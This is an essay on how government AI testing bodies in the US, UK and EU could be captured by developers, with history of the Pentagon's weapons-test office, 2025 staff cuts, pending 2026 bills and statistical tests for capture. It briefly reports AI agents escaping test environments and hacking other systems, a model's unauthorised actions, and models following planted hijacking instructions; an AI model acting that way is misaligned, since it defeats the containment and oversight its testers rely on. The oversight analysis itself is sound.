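The Pentagon opposed the idea. Supporting it would have meant admitting that earlier tests were poor or had not been done, and Richard DeLauer, the official in charge of weapons research, said his office already did the job. Officials sometimes asked contractors to help them fight other reforms. When legislators proposed a law on quality control in defence products, a Pentagon official asked industry representatives to help stop it. An industry representative told Chiarelli and Gagnon that such requests were normal, because "when the customer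 speaks, we listen".

The Pentagon was slow to carry out the law. Congress had told it to staff the office fully and appoint a civilian director by November 1983. Sixteen months after that deadline, the office had only half its staff, all of them military, and an air force general was running it temporarily. Officials blamed the director's salary of about $70,000 and the requirement that a director sell any defence investments, but reformers and journalists suspected stonewalling.

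The office also had limited control over tests. The armed services still designed and ran them, while the office approved the test plans and watched. It became involved only after development testing, which DeLauer's part of the Pentagon kept, and its temporary director compared the job to jumping on "a fast moving train".

In the same period, air force colonel James Burton called for live-fire tests of the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier. He wanted the army to shoot at a Bradley loaded as it would be in combat. The army objected strongly, and officials in the defence secretary's office tried to move Burton to another post. The New York Times attacked the transfer in its leading editorial. A new law on testing had evidently not made it safe for a tester to press for an unwelcome test, and Burton's best protection was publicity. The testing office's responsibilities now include live-fire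 tests, according to MeriTalk.

### The cut of May 2025

By 2025 the office had existed for more than 40 years. The president nominates its director and the Senate confirms them. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. When a report is classified, the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version at the same time.

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a deep cut to the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the armed forces. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent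 Test Office* (2025).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, from the committee members' letter | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian and military staff, from Military Times (2025) | 94 | 46 |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight, from the letter | 265 | 173 |

The two staff counts differ because one covers authorised civilian posts, some of them probably vacant, and the other covers people at work, including officers. The committee members say the office lost almost 80% of its budget.

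A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had simplified some processes but had left the remaining staff with more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. Those staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach the troops with unrecorded faults. The order also ended the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed the Pentagon's test data, and the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

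Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to the Pentagon's test office might speed up weapons delivery but would weaken independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). In June 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to reverse the cuts. That October she and another Democrat, Donald Norcross, called them "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Congress then passed a law requiring the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the office's director to carry out its duties.

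In their August 2026 letter, the committee members wrote that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had still not justified the cut. By then, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

Hegseth's order targeted functions that the law did not require, so the office kept its director's post and its duty to oversee major weapons. But the law had not fixed the number of staff. The later rule on funding let the defence secretary judge how much was enough, and it would be harder to evade if the director sent a separate estimate straight to Congress. The clause on unclassified reports required the director only to send them to Congress. The letter's argument that the public should also see them rested on Congress's "intent".

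Even so, the statute gave critics stronger grounds for complaint than CAISSI's supporters have had. Warren and the other signatories could cite specific duties and a public audit that showed how many posts had been lost. When CAISSI stopped publishing, Senator Budd could only ask the White House to let it resume, because no law required CAISSI to publish.

Contractors may have welcomed lighter oversight of their weapons, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the cut. The committee members asked Hegseth whether industry representatives had helped to choose the programmes that the office stopped overseeing. If the representatives had, the case would be much closer to capture. Without evidence of that, the cut is better evidence of executive control, which a statute limits only in the ways its exact wording specifies.

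### The EU's powers so far

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the Pentagon's testing office lacks, but it is formally much less independent. It is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

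By early December the Commission had made little visible use of these powers. It had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly that month, with any fine to come later.

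Those investigations would be a limited test of the Office's independence, because the companies had already disclosed the incidents. A stronger test would be for the Office to use its right of access to find something a developer had not reported. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the kind of internal testing in which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Office could inspect a product on sale but not the experiments that led to it, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

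### What each remedy would close

Adams mainly wanted contractors to disclose more. Proposals for AI testing go further, and each deals with a different channel of influence.

| Remedy | Channel it would close | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access | A developer's threat to withhold its next model | Help that the law does not require, such as engineers' time |
| Protected funding | Dependence on whoever defends the budget | Orders from ministers or the White House |
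| A duty to publish | Suppression of finished reports | Influence over the wording and the choice of tests |
| Waiting periods before staff join developers | Hopes of an early job offer | Friendships and a shared outlook |
| A clearinghouse that funds and assigns evaluators | Developers' choice of a lenient evaluator | Pressure on the clearinghouse itself |
| A formal role for public-interest groups | Private bargains between tester and developer | The groups' own interests and donors |

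A duty to publish would have mattered most in the United States in 2026. If the law had required CAISSI to publish its conclusions within 30 days of a model's release, withholding only details that would help an attacker, the officials who halted its reports in June would have had to break the law openly or get Congress to change it. The duty would also help testers who fear upsetting a developer, since they could say they had no choice but to publish.

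The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private evaluators, collect fees from developers and assign evaluators to companies. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits also relied on a central fund and assigned auditors.

The federation preferred accredited private firms partly because it expects federal agencies to become less independent. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so a president who could pressure an agency might also be able to influence which evaluators the clearinghouse accredited. The fees are also a weakness, because developers would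 choose whether to join and those with problems to hide would have the least reason to do so.

In a separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that federally funded research centres check the government's classified cyber tests. These centres work under agreements that restrict outside business, so they don't depend on developers' money. One of the centres it named was the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose support for the Pentagon's testing office Hegseth had ended in 2025. Such a centre is well protected from the companies it assesses but can still lose its work if it displeases the government.

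None of these arrangements gives outsiders a part in the process. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed one that does in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than through constant legal conflict, but saw that the long relationship this requires makes capture easier. Their solution, tripartism, was to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see the same information as the regulator and take part in its negotiations with the company. It could also take the company to court under the same law as the regulator, so a captured official could no longer protect the company just by doing nothing.

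Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a company might capture the group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role. A group that became too friendly with industry would then risk losing it. For AI, a few of the group's staff would need security clearance to read findings about weapons or cyberattacks. These staff could not repeat the details in public, but they could tell Congress if a published summary was misleading.

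In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for government-set safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. They did not ask for a role in this oversight themselves.

### The bills and the auditor plan

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own, and the White House had a plan based on voluntary commitments.

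| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model judged too dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |
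| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department would have to persuade a federal court |
| White House plan | Outside auditors hired by each company | The plan itself adds no blocking power |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to end testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged it the strongest of the three bills because government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally. One of its sponsors said Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

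But evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views, as Kwak argued bank regulators did. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Most of the bill would also not take effect for 18 months, and until then testers would still rely on companies to grant access voluntarily.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to private organisations, so it matters who approves and pays them. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee these organisations. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). But developers could black out trade secrets and security details, and their own reports are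 no substitute for a tester's findings.

Anthropic's draft gave developers more influence over their evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government could never set standards for them. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That condition would prevent an open bribe, but an evaluator could still go easy on a developer in the hope of being hired again next year. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Hashim quoted, expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

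To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The company that proposed this high bar had suggested in June that the government should be able to stop a model that failed its tests.

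Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had taken its best models off the market that summer. A court would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other objections.

The White House plan has the same weakness. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Each company would choose its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, so a developer that disliked one auditor's report could hire another the next year. The auditors may still find real problems, since the companies have their own reasons to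 fix security flaws.

Public debate over these proposals has mostly been about who tests and who can block a release, with less attention to the tester's budget and the later careers of its staff. Budget and careers could matter just as much, since Hegseth weakened the Pentagon's testing office without removing any of its legal duties.

### Whether power makes capture more likely

The strongest objection to this is that a testing body with the power to block models is more worth capturing than one that only gives advice. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $900 million, while a critical report from an advisory body would cost it $40 million in lost sales. Lobbying that cut the chance of either outcome by five percentage points would be worth $45 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. These figures are invented, but a blocked product is bound to cost a developer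 far more than an embarrassing report.

Rivals would also have more reason to lobby, because a company could gain months of sales if the testing body held back a competitor's model. Stigler would have expected the biggest developers to be the first to ask for a licensing system. A president could also use this power over releases to reward friendly companies and punish others.

A testing body without legal power is vulnerable too. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office although it had no power to cancel weapons. An advisory AI tester also needs the developer's consent to test each new model, which a regulator would not. Legal power therefore gives developers more to gain from capture but removes one of their easiest ways to achieve it, withholding consent. Which effect is larger probably depends on what other protections come with the power.

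Court review is one such protection, but it tends to favour the developer. A company whose model the government blocks will sue, and a judge will hear its complaint. If the government wrongly approves a dangerous model, there may be nobody with the right to challenge the decision. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits would learn to approve models. Anthropic's draft would have made this worse. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it required judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Giving a public-interest group the right to sue, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, would put some pressure on officials to block dangerous models.

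It would also help to separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether a company may release it. A developer that had won over the testers would then still have to convince the deciding official. If testers also had to publish their conclusions, winning over the official would not keep an unfavorable finding from the public. The June order did not separate the two roles, as the Federation of American Scientists complained. The SAFE AI Act would divide the work between evaluators and the commerce secretary, but CAISSI is part of the secretary's department, so one person could end up with authority over both.

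## How capture would show up, and how to tell it from other causes

No statute can block every channel of influence, so outsiders also need a way to recognise capture when it happens. Carpenter and Moss, whose definition requires intent and action by the industry, derived a standard of proof from it. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest required, in terms that somebody else could show to be wrong
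- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a critic argues that, within a month of a model's release, the public should learn how often its safeguards failed in government tests. The claim is specific enough to use because others can dispute it, perhaps by showing that such figures help attackers. The critic then finds that the testing body used to publish failure rates and stopped. This shows that the body's practice changed, but not who caused the change. To blame a developer, the critic would need something like messages in which the company asked for the change and officials gave way.

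The public interest is hard even to define. In an essay that ProMarket republished, Carpenter suggested taking it from the laws Congress has passed, but neither AISI nor CAISI has a founding statute. The nearest American substitute is the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI some specific tasks. But a White House plan can result from lobbying, so a testing body could follow it faithfully and still serve the industry.

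*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in The New Rambler, called their definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the federal board that once protected American airlines from new competitors comes closest to meeting it, but even there they found the airlines' role hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they consider false accusations more common.

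Published reports will almost never prove what a developer intended, but they can help an investigator decide where to look. Carpenter complained that society had never agreed on the "red flags" of capture. These signs depend partly on the kind of capture. Capture by an industry that wants weaker oversight, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, would produce mild verdicts, late reports and missing topics. Capture by large companies that want to keep rivals out would be more likely to produce harsh verdicts on those rivals.

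### Why a halt in publication proves little

A sign is evidence of capture only if capture makes it more likely than the rival explanation does. In terms of odds:

odds of capture after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign under capture ÷ chance of the sign under the rival explanation)

Critics who overlook executive control will greatly overestimate how strongly a halt in publication points to capture. Suppose, using invented figures, that a captured body would stop publishing 20% of the time, a body under a secretive White House 60% of the time, and a healthy body 2% of the time. An observer who began by thinking capture and White House secrecy equally likely should, after a halt, think capture only a third as likely as secrecy. If the observer had instead compared capture only with a healthy body, again starting from equal odds, the halt would have raised the odds to ten to one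 in favour of capture.

Which reports a testing body stops publishing can be more informative than the fact that it stopped. CAISSI's publication list, kept by NIST, includes assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, that appeared after the June instruction, so ABC News was too broad in November when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The list has no separate evaluation of an American model since the body's time as the US AI Safety Institute. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described the instruction as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models, and in practice the missing reports are on American models.

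This pattern weakens the security explanation for the halt. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it unsupervised, so learning that it will help with a cyberattack is at least as useful to an attacker as learning the same about a model that an American company monitors. Officials also published an American result in the GLM-5.2 report, the score of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A wish to protect American companies fits the pattern better, but both the developers and the White House could have had that wish.

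The halt also changed less than the news coverage implied. If the centre had already gone about 18 months without publishing an evaluation of an American model, the important shift came before June 2026, and an investigator who read only that month's messages might miss what caused it.

### Verdicts milder than an independent tester's

The most direct sign of capture would be a government testing body that judged models more leniently than testers who do not need developers' permission. To check, a researcher would need both testers' verdicts on the same models. The baseline would be how much the two disagree about models that anyone can download, since neither tester depends on the developer for access to those.

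An honest government tester could still report milder findings than an outsider. With private access, it might have seen a repair or a second layer of defence that the outsider could not. The outsider might also exaggerate, because alarming results attract attention and donations. Giving both testers the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, would help to separate these explanations. If the gap then closed, the difference in access had caused it. If it persisted for models that testers need the developer's permission to access, but not for downloadable ones, the testing body's dependence would be the likely cause, though this would not show that a developer had asked for leniency.

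Researchers would also have to decide in advance what "milder" means, because a high score for cyberattacks can both raise safety concerns and advertise the model's abilities. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the possible steps towards working exploits and GLM-5.2 achieved 21%. The report presented such results as a Chinese model lagging behind the American frontier, but a reader worried about cyberattacks could just as well conclude that the American model was more dangerous.

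### What twenty models could show

In a hypothetical example, two testers rate the same 20 models with no ties. One depends on developers for access and the other doesn't. If neither leans towards the developers, each is equally likely to give the milder verdict on any model, as in a coin toss. The dependent tester would then be milder on 14 or more models about 5.8% of the time (60,460 of 1,048,576 possible patterns).

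| Models on which the dependent tester is milder | How often chance alone gives that many or more |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% |

Researchers often treat a result as notable if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that convention, 15 milder verdicts would be notable but 14 would not, so whether the newspapers reported bias could depend on one borderline verdict.

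The test could also easily miss a real bias. Suppose the dependent tester favours developers and gives the milder verdict on 70% of models in the long run. It would reach the 15 out of 20 needed to detect the bias only about 42% of the time. Detecting a bias of that size four times out of five would take nearly 40 models.

Testing bodies examine few leading models a year. If both testers rated four a year, they would need five years to reach 20 and ten to reach 40, by which time the staff, the tests and perhaps the developers would have changed. After one year, even four milder verdicts out of four would prove little, since that result would occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

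In practice the evidence would be weaker, because results for different models are not independent. If five of the 20 models came from one family and shared a safeguard that only one tester knew about, a single disagreement could be counted five times. Even a statistically convincing result would show only that one tester was milder, not which one was right.

### Results just under a threshold

Developers set thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" category for cyber risk, at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A tester under pressure might report results just below such a threshold, as the Gujarat auditors did with smoke. To detect this, a researcher would need numerical results for many models and a threshold on the same scale.

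If nobody adjusted the figures, about as many results should fall just below the line as just above it. Suppose 15 results were close to the line and 12 of them fell below it. The probability of 12 or more falling below it by chance alone is about 1.8%.

Developers could produce the same cluster honestly. If the threshold is 40, a company has good reason to keep a model's score at 39 to avoid expensive safeguards. It might also strengthen a safeguard only until it passes. In both cases, a second tester who measured the same versions would find the same cluster. If the first tester had biased the results, the second set of measurements would be more spread out, as the independent readings in Gujarat were.

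One sign of capture would be results clustering just on the favourable side of a threshold, but this is mostly impossible to check because many thresholds describe what a model could help somebody do, without giving a score. The best-known AISI result near a threshold fell on the unfavourable side, with AISI's December report supporting OpenAI's decision to put two models in the Critical category.

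### Delays that follow launch dates

A developer may prefer bad test results to come out after a launch, when reviewers and buyers have already made up their minds, and a captured tester might delay its report as a favour. Outsiders usually know only when the launch and the report took place. To detect such a delay, they would also need to know when the tester finished, when the developer learned the result, and when it fixed any flaw.

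Testers have a good reason to delay reporting a flaw, because publishing it before the developer repairs it could help attackers. If that is why they wait, the report should come out after the repair, regardless of the launch date. Favorable reports describe no flaws that need repair, so they should come out sooner. If favorable reports came out before launches and damaging ones came out after, even when the developer had finished the repairs before launch, security concerns would not explain the delay.

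CAISI's reports on Chinese models provide a rough baseline for publication delays, since the centre had no known agreement with their developers to protect. It published its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and its assessment of Kimi K3 after seven days. The report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, but NIST (2026) did not post it until 17 July, a month after the model came out. Ordinary office work may explain the nine-day gap, though the same gap before an American launch would have looked suspicious.

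AISI published its reports on Mythos and on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions about as quickly as the fastest of these. But AISI chose which reports to publish, and outsiders cannot measure the delay of any it has not published.

### American reports on Chinese models

A testing body might also treat developers more harshly in public if it has no access agreement with them. CAISI's reports on Chinese models look like an example, at least from the way the government introduced them. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, contrasted American AI with "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST.

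That evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, the two companies that then had agreements with the centre. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

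Later reports were more mixed. Most concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Published | Model | Main criticisms | Main findings in its favour | Censorship results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Behind American models on performance, cost, security and adoption | None among the headline findings | Yes |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind leading American models on cyber and software tasks | Most capable Chinese model at its release | Yes |
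| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, and weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks | No |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Weaker biological safeguards than American models, and no refusals to build exploits | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it | No |
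| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, with AISI | Well behind the best American models on cyberattacks, with safeguards that did not stop it attempting them | Better than GLM-5.2 at the same tasks | No |

CAISI took some care with the measurements themselves. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro without choosing them by their results, which made it harder to pick only tests that the model would fail. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model correctly. In December 2025, CAISI published a table in which the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on software engineering by 56% to 43%. A tester trying to flatter American companies would be unlikely to publish that result.

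The clearer difference is in how the centre disclosed flaws. It reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI privately, and the public learned of them only after OpenAI had repaired them. It published DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking in a comparison with its American competitors. Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. OpenAI can repair a product that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, so warning them publicly may be the only useful remedy.

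A fairer comparison would use an American open-weight model with the same weakness, or an American developer without an agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached their agreements with the centre only in May 2026. If the centre punished companies for having no agreement, it could have bought ordinary access to their products before then and published critical reports. Its publication list includes no such reports, which suggests that a developer's nationality mattered more than whether it had granted access.

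The president's AI Action Plan told the centre to research Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of them. Executive control therefore explains these reports without any request from a developer. To argue for capture, a critic would have to show that American companies had asked for this instruction, and could start with the submissions they made to the White House while officials were drafting the plan.

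Testers outside the United States also examine Chinese models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment on 30 October 2026 which found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Choosing to study a powerful model that anyone can download is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, and the absence of comparable reports on American models is stronger evidence.

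*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of what such reports might contain. It assessed a Chinese model, but the most alarming abilities it reported belonged to that model's competitors. One test measured whether models could turn known software flaws into attacks that let them run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this in 41 tasks, while the most capable models, which the text does not name, managed it in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, the best American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, against 17 for Kimi K3. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

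### Dropped topics

If developers could choose what a testing body examined, they would not need to influence its verdicts. A researcher could check for this by comparing the topics in each report with those in earlier reports and with the body's instructions. A topic that disappeared soon after findings on it embarrassed a developer would deserve attention, especially if the body still had the staff and methods to cover it.

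CAISI's reports did drop one topic, which was how often Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The December 2025 assessment found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them when questioned in Chinese and about 7% in English. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results, although the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for them. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

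This omission is poor evidence of capture by American developers, because the censorship results had made their products look better. Diplomacy towards China or a decision to focus limited time on cyberattacks could explain it. The June halt cannot have caused it, because the DeepSeek report of 1 May had already left the topic out.

The centre left cost comparisons out of two reports, which is too few to show a motive but could easily look suspicious. It reported in 2025 that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, and in May 2026 that DeepSeek's new model was usually cheaper than its American equivalent. The July report on GLM-5.2 did not compare costs, so a critic could say that the centre dropped the subject once the results favoured DeepSeek. But the December 2025 assessment had not compared costs either, when the only published result still favoured the Americans. The centre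 seems to have covered cost inconsistently.

AISI's remit also narrowed. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Developers may have welcomed this, since those subjects concern the everyday behaviour of products used by millions of people. But ministers took the decision openly and said they wanted AISI to concentrate on serious security risks. Before treating the change as capture, one would need to know whether developers lobbied for it and whether AISI gave up work it considered important.

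### When developers use the tester as a shield

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the federal commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The commission could also protect the companies from harsher laws. An AI developer could use a testing body in the same way, by telling legislators that government experts already examine its models.

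Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Similarly, developers' praise for their testers doesn't prove capture, because even a strict and independent body can be convenient for companies that want to avoid something stricter.

Lobbying letters, testimony and comments on draft laws would show how often developers use this argument. This could be compared with what they say about testing when no new law is under discussion. OpenAI came close to making this argument in June 2026, when it asked Congress for more testing without requiring government approval of releases, but by September it wanted mandatory rules.

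If a developer told Congress that a test had shown its model to be safe, an independent testing body could reply that the test had covered only a few risks. AISI has already made the general point by saying that it does not issue safety certificates. A body that repeatedly let such claims stand, while correcting critics who exaggerated the dangers, would give much better grounds for suspecting capture than the developer's claims would.

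### Who can see the rules

A captured body benefits from keeping outsiders away, but national security agencies do it too. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to know who read each withheld document, who commented on it and what legal reason officials gave for withholding it. The Pentagon's testing office offers a baseline, since the law requires it to give Congress an unclassified version of each classified report.

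Secrecy about the general terms on which companies submit their models needs more explanation than secrecy about the details of a biological test, especially when the companies can read those terms. In the United States, the administration showed its unclassified framework to participating developers but not to the public. Tucker (2026) noted in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a process with so many confidential details could influence how companies develop AI.

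Officials could tell these explanations apart by releasing the framework with only the sensitive passages removed. If the remaining text contained ordinary procedures, the most likely reason for withholding it would be habitual secrecy. If it contained concessions that developers had requested, such as a right to delay publication, that would suggest capture but not prove it, because officials might have agreed to the same terms for their own reasons.

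### The signs as of December 2026

| Sign | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts milder than an independent tester's | Unobservable: nobody has published enough matched verdicts | Unobservable: no recent public evaluations of American models |
| Results just under danger thresholds | Unobservable: too few numerical thresholds and results | Unobservable: the same problem, with fewer reports |
| Delays that follow launch dates | Not seen: its reports on Mythos and Mythos 5 came out within days | Unobservable: no recent reports on American models to time |
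| Dropped topics | Seen: bias and freedom of speech, by ministers' decision | Seen: censorship in Chinese models, which did not help American developers |
| Harsher public treatment of developers without agreements | Not seen: its most damaging report was about Anthropic's model | Seen: but nationality explains it better than the lack of an agreement |
| Developers citing the tester to resist binding rules | Not seen: no clear public example | Seen: OpenAI proposed testing without government approval |
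| Outsiders shut out | Not seen: it withholds sensitive results but publishes its main findings | Seen: the White House withheld the testing framework |

White House direction could have produced three of the four possible signs of capture at CAISI: the missing censorship results, the focus on Chinese models and the hidden framework. Counting these three as separate evidence would make the case for capture look stronger than it is. The fourth, OpenAI's proposal, describes what a developer wanted from its tester, not what the tester did.

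Anyone who checks for many signs of capture will sometimes find one by chance. If each of seven signs had a 5% chance of appearing at a healthy body, and the signs were independent, at least one would appear about 30% of the time. Critics can reduce this risk by stating in advance which sign they expect, at which body, and over what period.

AISI's record looks better partly because it publishes more. But readers cannot tell from its published reports whether it softened or left out a moderately serious finding. AISI could make some of this visible without disclosing anything sensitive. For each model, it could publish the dates it received access, told the developer its findings and released its report, along with the number of findings it withheld.

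Someone with access to drafts and messages could learn much more. Carpenter thought inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, had the right investigative tools to trace an industry's influence, but worried that they were too busy. An inspector general examining CAISI could compare each draft with the final version and find out who asked for each change. When a developer had asked for a change, officials' replies would show whether they agreed with the request on its merits or gave in to pressure.
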